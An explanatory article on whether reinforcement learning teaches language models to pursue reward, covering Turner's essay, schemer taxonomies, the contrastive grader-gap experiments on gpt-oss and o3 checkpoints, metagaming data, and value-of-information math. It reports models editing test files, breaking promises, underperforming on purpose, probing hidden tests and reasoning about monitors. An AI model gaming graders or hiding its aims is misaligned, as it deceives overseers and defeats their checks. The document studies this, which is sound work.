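# How the variety and visibility of graders in training affect whether a model pursues reward

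## Two ways to earn reward, and the training choices that separate them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it to make high-scoring behavior more common. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents, use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The scores come from a grader, which may be a set of software tests, another model or a person.

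A model can earn high scores by learning to do the tasks, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards and supplying that. The results look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, but they differ where the grader is wrong or missing. Researchers disagree about which of these reinforcement learning tends to teach. They have several ideas about how developers could set up grading to influence which one a model learns, and some of these ideas are much better tested than others.

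### How a grader shapes a model

Training repeats one cycle many times. The model receives a prompt, such as a request for a Python function that takes a list of user accounts and returns the names of the administrators. It writes an attempt one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that its neural network computes. A grader gives the finished attempt a numerical score, such as 1 if the function passes every test and 0 if it fails any. An algorithm then makes small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the choices in a high-scoring attempt become slightly more likely and those in a low-scoring attempt slightly less likely.

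Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An environment is a type of training task together with its tools, files and grader. An episode is a series of actions that share one score, such as a single attempt at a simple coding task. A grader can be a test suite, which runs the program and checks its output; a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer; or a model judge, which is a language model that checks the answer against written instructions.

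One detail of the update matters for everything that follows. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from a nonprofit AI safety group, gives the rule for the basic family of methods, called policy gradient. The algorithm strengthens the action at step t in proportion to its return:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Language models usually get a single reward R at the end of the episode. With no discounting (γ = 1), every G_t then equals R, so training gives every token in the attempt the same weight. This includes the line that solved the problem, a pointless comment, and any reasoning the model wrote beforehand about what the tests probably check. Only averaging over many attempts separates the tokens that helped earn reward from those that didn't, so guessing about the tests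 will still be reinforced if it helps.

### One program, two policies

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what will score well guide its behavior. "Belief" here can mean just that the network holds information about the grader and that different information would lead to different output. A task heuristic, by contrast, is a learned way of doing a kind of task that earns reward without representing the grader.

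A programmer can write the function that lists administrators with a list comprehension, which builds the whole list in one line, or with a for-loop, which starts with an empty list and appends names one by one. Both are ordinary Python and produce the same list. Suppose the training grader checks that the function works and adds a small bonus for comprehensions, which users also happen to like.

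After enough training, one policy has the task heuristic of writing a list comprehension whenever it needs to make one list from another. A different policy has learned to look for signs of how the grader works, infer that it rewards list comprehensions, and write one for that reason. Both write the same line of code and receive the bonus.

Now the developers reverse the bonus, so that the grader rewards loops. Users still prefer comprehensions. Before any further training, both policies come across a configuration file that states the new rule. The reward-seeking policy writes a loop, but the policy with the heuristic still writes a comprehension, because the way it produces code doesn't depend on the grader.

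The two policies behave differently only when a policy has information about the grader that training has not yet acted on. If the developers reverse the bonus and no trace of the change reaches the model, both policies keep writing comprehensions. If training then continues for long enough under the new rule, both end up writing loops, because loops now score higher and the updates wear away the old heuristic. The comparison also depends on the users' taste being known and unchanged. If it were unknown, a policy that aimed only to please users might switch to loops because it took the new bonus as evidence of what users like.

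Højmark and colleagues based a measurement on this contrast between loops and comprehensions, and found that some of the models they tested followed the grader. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. For example, a model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training environments.

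### Does training on reward produce a model that aims at reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model pursue reward, though its definition can seem to imply that it does. He uses the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He argues that policy-gradient training will not generally produce agents that value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

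His argument is based on the fact that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network has just been recognizing trash, gripping it and moving it, so the button strengthens those routines. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes the updates. It could now get reward by pressing the button itself, but no past update has strengthened a routine for getting the button pressed, so Turner argues that the robot has no motive to press it. A reward optimizer is most likely to develop if an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, because reward can then strengthen those thoughts.

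Turner gives two replies to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, whatever the details. First, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that care about food, mates and offspring, not about genetic fitness as such. Second, training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red objects.

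That second reply holds up well, but it gives no reason to expect reward-seeking over a task heuristic, or the reverse. The trash example depends on the premise that the robot begins with routines for handling trash and no thoughts about reward. A language model, by contrast, has already been exposed in pretraining to textbooks on reinforcement learning and discussions of how test suites work. Its attempts can therefore include guesses about the grader from the start, and the updates can strengthen those guesses like anything else. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed what pretraining would change. He has since given up this step of the argument for language models, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously turn one into a reward optimizer.

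Others never accepted the general claim. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In a later note, Turner limits the essay's claim to policy-gradient methods, which include the ones most relevant here.

His claim is also only about whether models value reward for its own sake. A coding model that guesses what the hidden tests check, because passing them is how it gets the job done, doesn't value reward in that way, so it is consistent with the essay. It is still reward-seeking under the definition that Højmark and colleagues use.

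### What survives selection

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris addressed the question with what they call the behavioral selection model. They define cognitive patterns as any computations inside the network that influence its actions. Those actions earn reward, the reward strengthens or weakens the patterns behind them, and the patterns that survive training then drive the model's behavior in deployment. To predict what a trained model will be like, they ask which patterns would do the most to cause their own survival through the actions they influence.

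Redwood Research describes three families that do about equally well by this standard. Fitness-seekers aim to be selected, or aim for something that leads almost directly to selection. The standard example is a model that aims for reward on the current episode. Schemers want something beyond selection, such as long-term power, and pursue reward because they must get through training to have a chance of getting it. Kludges are bundles of narrower drives that together happen to produce high-scoring behavior. A kludge can be a large collection of task heuristics, and it can include bad habits if the grader rewards them.

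Joe Carlsmith's earlier taxonomy in *Scheming AIs* (2023) includes a better-behaved type of model, the training saint, which directly pursues the goal specified by the reward process. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the saint wants gold coins and doesn't care about the reward. This is good only to the extent that the developers specified what they really wanted.

If all of these earn about the same reward, something other than reward has to decide between them. Redwood Research calls these other factors "implicit priors". They include how simple a pattern is, how many situations it applies to, and whether it includes reasoning that training never uses. The selection model and Turner's essay are closer than their reputations suggest, because on both accounts selection for reward does not single out reward-seekers. They differ on how seriously to take reward-seeking as a candidate,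 and Turner's original reasons for dismissing it are much weaker for a language model that already has the concept of a grader.

### Why the scores cannot settle it

Training pushes up the expected score, which one can write as

J(π) = E[R(x, y)],

the average of the grader's score R over training prompts x and over attempts y that the policy π writes in response. The quantity depends on π only through the probabilities it gives to different attempts. Two policies that give the same probabilities on the training prompts have the same J, whatever goes on inside them. So no learning curve and no final score can reveal which one the developers have. (The next update can still move the two networks differently, because it acts on their weights. This is one way that the history of a training run can matter even when its scores don't show it.)

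The standard remedy for most faults of this kind is to widen the training data until the wrong rule and the right one give different answers. An agent that learned to run to the right, because the coin was always there, starts losing points when its trainers move the coin. Højmark and colleagues point out why this may fail against reward-seeking. Here the wrong rule is "do what the grader rewards," and every new environment has a grader. A policy that reads each grader correctly gets full reward in all of them. It loses reward when it misreads one, but the correction may just as well improve its guesses about what graders reward as stop it from guessing.

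### Reward hacking, and reward as a means

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. It overlaps with reward-seeking, but each can occur without the other, although people often treat them as the same thing. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent hacked its reward without any representation of a grader. A language model with a fixed habit of hard-coding the answers that faulty tests expect is similar. Conversely, a reward-seeking model whose grader is accurate may produce honest, correct work for years.

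A related concept is metagaming, a word researchers at OpenAI use for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. A model can metagame without seeking reward if it ignores whatever it concludes about the grader.

A terminal reward-seeker treats reward or the grader's approval as an end in itself. An instrumental reward-seeker pursues approval for the sake of something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later, and the schemer is the most worrying version. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both, since under oversight both behave in ways that track their beliefs about the grader.

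The two should behave differently once oversight stops mattering, because an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying a grader that can no longer affect what it cares about. Redwood Research also discusses "honest tests," in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training process inside a sealed environment. A model that wants only reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even knowing that the developers may then decline to release it, while a schemer should hold back. The test is less reliable if the model suspects a trick, since it may then hold back regardless of its goals.

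Which of the two is more likely is still disputed. The schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should score well now. In Carlsmith's toy example, a network can perform just under 10,000 steps in sequence, and spending ten of them on that conclusion uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Since almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, the schemer doesn't need to represent one particular, possibly complicated goal, but he estimates that this saves at most a millionth of the network's parameters. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving in parameters, though nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. He still gives scheming roughly a 25% chance in goal-directed models that understand their own situation, a figure he says comes from his gut.

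### Four choices in the training setup

Since the scores don't settle which way a model learns to earn reward, something else in the training setup must, and developers control at least four parts of that setup. Grader variety is how much the graders differ across environments in what they reward and how they work. Grader visibility is how much the policy can read or infer, while it acts, about which grader is scoring it and how that grader works. Developers can also hold out an evaluator, so that its scores never train or select the model, or randomize the grading by picking the grader or its checks at random for each episode. Finally, they can keep the policy close to its reference model, the model that reinforcement learning starts from. They usually do this with a KL penalty, which reduces reward in proportion to how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference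 model's.

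## Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Testing whether any of these choices matters requires a measure of reward-seeking that doesn't depend on the training score. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published one in July 2026. They change what a model believes its grader wants, try to keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's behavior changes to match.

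### Why the belief has to come from training

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. This sometimes works. Late in its training, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 returned an even number to a user who wanted an odd one, because a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, argues that prompts can't give a reliable measurement because models may distrust what they read there.

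The selected transcripts show how this kind of test goes wrong. One model sided with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward that choice. Another believed the grader's stated preference was a trap and obeyed OpenAI's leadership instead. Both would appear loyal to people, although the first was reasoning about its grader throughout. Such a test could easily give the highest scores to the models that reason most about being graded.

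The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model further on invented texts until it treats a chosen claim as background knowledge. They first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model broke this description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook passages, totaling roughly 10 million tokens. The model under study then learned to predict these texts word by word, as it did in pretraining. In one invented transcript of a company meeting, a speaker explains that OpenAI's chief executive thinks double quotation marks reflect the company's core values.

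The documents describe only what various parties reward or prefer, and never show an AI model complying. If they did, a model that read them might copy that behavior, and the change in its own behavior would not be evidence of whether it cares what the grader wants.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Documents about the grader alone would not be enough to show whether a model follows it. The model might write more list comprehensions just because it had been trained on millions of words about them, or because it treated the grader's preference as evidence of what users like.

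Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem early on. They had trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the company's leadership. They then gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and it wrote comprehensions. They call this belief transfer. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so it couldn't show which one the model cared about.

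Their remedy is to set two authorities against each other and train two copies of the same model. In the first copy's documents, the grader G prefers some feature f, such as comprehensions, while another authority D prefers the opposite, such as for-loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If R is the share of answers that contain f, the measure is

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

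If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows D has a negative gap, and one that ignores both authorities has a gap near zero. Both copies read equal amounts about both styles, so any effect of familiarity should cancel out. Serving D can also no longer explain why a model does what G wants.

D is the users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU regulation. The regulation serves as a control because a coding model has little reason to think about it. Besides comprehensions or loops, the researchers use two other stylistic choices, which are double or single quotation marks and code that catches errors or stops when something goes wrong. None of these choices has a right answer, so a shift has little to do with how well the model programs.

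Before subtracting rates and averaging over features, they convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Raw percentages understate changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11. Without the conversion, a preference would barely show up in a feature that the model nearly always uses. A small correction keeps rates of exactly 0% or 100% from producing infinite values.

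### Tests on models with a known disposition

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version had an 81-point gap on comprehensions when the documents set the grader against users.

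On three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader instead of users. The researchers attribute this to the model they built rather than to the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the extra training moved the gap toward users on all four sets. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It also suggests that how the gap changes from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the sign of any single gap.

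The procedure also changes the behavior it measures. Before the document training, these three models acted for their chosen authority in 67% to 72% of held-out conflicts. Afterwards they did so in 37% to 46%, still about three times as often as they acted for either rival.

A less artificial check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with unit tests as the only grader. Both models learned to hack the tests by editing the test files. Nobody had trained them on transcripts about pleasing a grader, so the apparent motive is much harder to build in by accident. On comprehensions, averaged over the three rival authorities, the gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers separately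 had the impression that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly.

The documents never mention test files. If training on hacks had taught the gpt-oss model only to edit tests, its way of building lists should not have changed when its beliefs about a grader's preferences changed, so the training seems to have taught it something broader. The evidence for Kimi is weaker because its gaps were small or even negative on one set of tasks, and because the documents were about OpenAI's leadership and graders, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

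### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not yet given these checkpoints any safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these involve an awkward situation, such as having to decide whether to falsify a compliance report, but for this measurement the researchers scored only the style of the code.

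Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against each of the three other authorities. The estimated probability of a real increase was 1.000, rounded to three decimal places, in all three pairings. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. If later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing documents, those results should have changed too.

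The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that involve an ethical dilemma. The researchers don't know why, but one of their guesses is that the model recalled the implanted facts less often on those tasks.

A model may also follow its grader because it doesn't recall what its developer wants. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that graders prefer single quotes but not that the leadership wanted double ones. This fits the definition of following the grader, even though the model didn't knowingly put the grader ahead of its developer. Højmark and colleagues considered whether better absorption of the documents, or longer reasoning with more chances to recall them, could explain the trend, and concluded that neither adequately does.

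Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish a programming task. To get the necessary administrator rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swap these priorities. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts per condition in which the model made the promise and then broke it.

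| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grows from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader runs unit tests, it made the promise and edited the file anyway.

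The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not cause the dishonesty behind the 87%. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did make it more honest. The experiment therefore shows that this checkpoint could be honest and that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, perhaps because both sets of documents discuss promises at length. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

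### How far to trust the gap

Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe repeatedly before they got reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the implanted belief never took hold. Their own tasks are mostly short, but they give the same warning about complicated tasks, where a model may recite a fact correctly when asked and still fail to use it.

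Most of the reported rates also come from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. That spread is small compared with a gap of 78 points, but any two of the five sets of documents shared more than 80% of their texts, so new documents might produce more variation.

The finetuned copy is also a different model from the one the researchers want to know about, and they didn't compare the two broadly on unrelated prompts. They may have left out an authority that matters more to the model than the grader does, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Future models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal. Some of these problems affect the comparison between early and late checkpoints less than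 they affect any single gap. For instance, if the documents about graders are more convincing than those about the leadership, that should affect both checkpoints.

### What the model wrote about its graders

The model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working toward an answer, provides a different kind of evidence. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI examined metagaming in the same stretch of o3's training. Its researchers had noticed that the released model sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test, and they wanted to know where this came from.

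On alignment tests, the share of transcripts with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% over the capabilities training, although that training included no alignment environments. On capabilities tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming, which also covers guesses about hidden tests, scoring and monitors, rose on both kinds of test. The model more often wrote about reward and searched its files for a grader. It also developed its own vocabulary, increasingly using words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight from outside the scenario.

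In the test about falsifying reports, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model writing more. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when researchers asked it afterwards, so its inclination to think about oversight probably grew more than its ability to detect it.

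Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments during this period, so it is unlikely that the model learned to think about graders mainly because training rewarded successful hacks. Thinking about graders may have helped the model with ordinary tasks by suggesting what hidden tests would check, but the study doesn't establish this. The model also didn't become generally malicious. In one of the tests that OpenAI examined closely, the model reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

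Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In this version, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated over training. The increase disappeared when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

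OpenAI's later training, which included safety work, didn't reliably remove metagaming or misaligned actions. On an impossible coding task, metagaming went from 62.1% at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released o3. On the question-and-answer test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the report-falsification test, however, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the released model behaves well on that test for good reasons or has stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Metagaming seems to be rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled assistant turns in ChatGPT.

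Both studies follow one training run over time. Neither varies how many kinds of grader the model trained with, or how much of a grader it could see. Between early and late checkpoints, the amount of practice, the number of tasks and the model's capability all increased together. The results are good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from them which part of the setup made it grow. OpenAI reports that metagaming also increased in more recent runs, so o3 is probably not an exception.

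### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its Claude models, contain related findings. As Højmark and colleagues summarize them, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote guesses about what a grader would check and shaped their answers to suit it. Anthropic also monitored the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works, and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

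Using probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily hacked environments differently from secure ones. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the model's representation of the grader by steering, which means altering activations directly. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This result goes further than the monitor's finding because it suggests that information about the grader was helping the model score well. But steering can also damage unrelated abilities, and a drop in reward alone wouldn't show whether the model had lost one of those or a useful guess about the grader.

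Højmark and colleagues classify these as findings about grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking. Other behavior is stronger evidence of reward-seeking. According to their summary of another Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite.

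On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least some cases, then, the model aimed its actions at the grader without mentioning it, and checking only what the model writes would miss those cases.

### Learned habit or flexible pursuit?

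The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected in 2026 that people were conflating two results of reinforcement learning. One is a reflex, a behavior that earned reward in training and now appears whether or not it makes sense. The other is flexible pursuit of reward, in which the model adapts its behavior to what it learns about its situation. Giving the model new evidence distinguishes the two, as with the two policies that both wrote list comprehensions.

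nostalgebraist's main examples of reflexes are the verbal tics of current models. A user can tell Claude Fable 5 that a stock phrase irritates him, and the model may agree, explain intelligently why the phrase doesn't work, and then use it again. A model that was trying to please this user, or even a judge who stood in for him, ought to stop. nostalgebraist suspects that a few fixed phrases satisfied the model judges in training so easily that the model never needed to consider who was reading. He thinks most of the misbehavior people meet in everyday use is also reflex, including models' habit of overstating how well a task went.

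He agrees that flexible pursuit exists. He accepts the results of the contrastive experiments, and he regards the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during evaluations as clear cases of it. But he proposes that models pursue reward mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score, but he reports that it essentially never cheats when he uses it for his own programming.

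Bronson Schoen, who worked on both the contrastive study and the metagaming study, replied that the view of models as having just a bundle of leftover habits was empirically wrong and predicted their behavior less and less well. He thought nostalgebraist gave too much weight to his own experience, since other programmers regularly see models hack in ordinary work. He said the contrastive study was meant to show rigorously that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. When nostalgebraist answered that he was already convinced of this and had claimed only that the behavior depends on context, Schoen called that a far weaker claim than the essay had seemed to make.

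They also disagreed about which work is ungraded. nostalgebraist had pointed out that Sol is very good at software design, which he thought was too vague to train on directly. He inferred that Sol's skills had spread further than its bad behavior. Schoen thought AI companies probably do train on such work, using model judges that follow rubrics written by other models. If so, Sol's good conduct in design discussions may partly reflect what those judges reward.

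The experiments support Schoen on the narrow point. A fixed habit can't explain why a model switches from double quotes to single ones when two sets of documents differ only in who prefers which. This applies to some released models as well as unfinished checkpoints, since the ordinary gpt-oss-120b had a 33-point gap before anyone trained it to hack. But these results don't show that Fable's tics, or a coding agent's inflated progress reports, are attempts to please a grader. The contrastive method could test that directly by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether judges like a particular phrase and counting how often each copy uses it.

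A later experiment at Anthropic supports the idea that context matters. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the most badly flawed environments they could find. Hacker Opus cheated freely on graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular Opus, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would comply if the researchers added a notice that it would be graded and placed a grader in plain view. Ordinary conversations with such a model would give little warning of how it behaves when it thinks it is being graded.

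## When knowing the grader earns extra reward

Hacker Opus complied with a harmful request only when it was notified of grading and could plainly see the grader. One reason training might teach a model to use such information is that, in some environments, a policy that can identify which grader will score its work can earn more than any policy that can't. In other environments, this information makes no difference to the score.

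### Calculating the gain

Suppose that any of several graders might score an attempt at the same task. Write R(a, g) for the reward that grader g gives to behavior a. The gain from knowing the grader is then

gain = E_g[max_a R(a, g)] − max_a E_g[R(a, g)].

E_g is an average over graders, weighted by how often each one appears, and max_a takes the highest value across behaviors. So the gain is the average reward of a policy that chooses the highest-reward behavior for each grader, minus the average reward of the best policy that behaves the same way with every grader. The gain can't be negative, because a policy that can distinguish graders can still behave the same way with all of them.

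Decision theorists call this the value of information. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes it as the utility an agent can gain by observing a variable.

Suppose two graders score a programming task equally often. Grader A is a model judge that favors short code. Grader B runs tests on many unusual inputs, so it favors thorough code.

| Policy | Reward from A | Reward from B | Average |
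|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes short code | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Always writes thorough code | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Writes whichever suits the grader | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The best fixed policy writes thorough code and earns 0.65, so knowing the grader adds 0.35. Alternating between the two styles at random doesn't help, since the average reward then falls between 0.60 and 0.65.

A policy will usually have only a hint about its grader. Suppose the name of a file points to the right grader with probability q. A policy that trusts the file name earns 1.0 when the name is right. When it is wrong, the policy earns 0.3 from A or 0.2 from B, which averages 0.25. Its expected reward is therefore

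q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.75q.

A cue that is right 75% of the time gives 0.8125. The break-even point, where the formula gives 0.65, is an accuracy of about 53%. Below that, trusting the cue earns less than writing thorough code every time, so the cue is worth nothing. (A cue that is nearly always wrong would be useful again, because the policy could do the opposite.)

The threshold is this low only because the two graders are equally common and the two fixed policies earn almost the same reward. If A scored 90% of attempts, always writing short code would earn 0.92. Perfect knowledge of the grader would then add only 0.08, and following a cue would increase reward only if the cue were right more than about 89% of the time. Training therefore gives a policy little incentive to detect a rare grader unless the cues are very accurate.

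Having many graders doesn't guarantee a large gain from knowing which one is in use. If a skilled model can write compact code that also handles unusual inputs, and the same code earns 0.9 from both graders, knowing the grader adds only 0.1. The gain depends on whether the graders reward incompatible things, and a more capable model may find compromises that a weaker one can't.

The formula also leaves out the effort a model spends learning about the grader. A model that searches its files for a grading script could have spent that effort on the task. Even so, Højmark and colleagues report that both the early and late o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader at appreciable rates, up to a third of attempts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

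### One grader or many, hidden or visible

For a policy that sees some cue c before it acts, the gain becomes

gain from cue = E_c[max_a E[R(a, g) | c]] − max_a E[R(a, g)],

where E[R(a, g) | c] is the average reward for behavior a among the cases in which that cue appears. The gain disappears under either of two conditions. If there is only one grader, there is nothing to average over, and both terms equal the best reward that this grader gives. If the cue carries no information about the grader, the average is the same whichever cue appears, so the terms are again equal. With the numbers from the illustration, the four combinations are:

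| | Policy can't tell which grader it faces | Policy can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Only grader A | Short code earns 1.0; gain 0 | Short code earns 1.0; gain 0 |
| Graders A and B | Thorough code earns 0.65; gain 0 | Code that suits the grader earns 1.0; gain 0.35 |

A policy can earn extra reward from knowing the grader only if the graders vary and it can see or guess which one it faces. If graders are drawn at random and the draw is hidden, the setup belongs in the lower left cell, provided that nothing the policy reads reveals which grader was drawn.

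The policy in that cell could earn 0.35 more with better information. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for the difference between the two lower cells. The paper analyzes causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects an agent's observations, decision and reward. A variable has value of information if the agent would do better by observing it. It has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision at least sometimes when the variable changes. A hidden grader's identity has value of information but no response incentive. If a good cue reveals the identity, it also has a response incentive.

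Developers who rely on hiding the grader should therefore worry about leaks. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can gain access to a variable through correlations that nobody anticipated. For example, a leftover file name that differs between the two graders can accidentally move the setup from the lower left cell to the lower right.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a test for response incentives. The test first removes the arrows from observations that can't help the agent. A response incentive is then possible exactly when a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision. The theorem shows only what is possible given the diagram. A file name that is right 52% of the time has the same diagram as one that is right 75% of the time, but every optimal policy ignores the first and follows the second. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare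 the strength of different incentives, so developers still need to know the actual rewards and accuracies.

In the calculation for the table's top row, two graders count as different whenever they reward different behavior on the same prompt, so a single program that runs new tests for each task may count as many graders. Reading a file that contains the expected outputs can greatly increase the reward of a model that can't solve the problem, but not of one that already solves it reliably.

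This may help explain why Redwood Research's gpt-oss model became far more responsive to beliefs about graders, even though the test-hacking models trained with only one kind of grader, unit tests. Perhaps the test files differed enough between tasks that attending to each one earned more reward. Or thinking about the grader may have helped the model discover the hack sooner, which a comparison of finished policies would miss. The results don't settle which explanation is right.

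Those models could change their tests as well as read them. Everitt and colleagues call the reason to do this an instrumental control incentive, which can arise when a decision affects the reward through some variable, such as the contents of a test file. Being able to change the tests can even make knowing the grader less valuable. If one edit made every grader award the full 1.0, a model that always made that edit would gain nothing by telling the graders apart.

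### Following instructions and following the grader

Suppose the user asks for the shortest possible program in the tasks that A scores, and for code that handles every unusual input in the tasks that B scores. A policy that simply follows instructions now earns 1.0. It behaves differently under the two graders only because the user asked for different things.

The reward for attention to the grader is whatever a policy can earn beyond this. If i stands for the instructions and c for any other cue about the grader, the extra gain is

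extra gain = E[max_a E[R(a, g) | i, c]] − E[max_a E[R(a, g) | i]].

If the instructions fully explain the difference between the graders, identifying the grader earns nothing extra. If they match the grader only 90% of the time, a policy that follows them earns 0.925, and one that also identifies the grader can earn another 0.075. If the instructions are only "write good code", identifying the grader can still earn the full 0.35.

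Instructions should be understood to include what a competent reader would infer from the task. A program that calculates drug doses needs thorough code even if the user doesn't say so. A model that writes thorough code for that reason is serving the user, even though a grader may also reward it.

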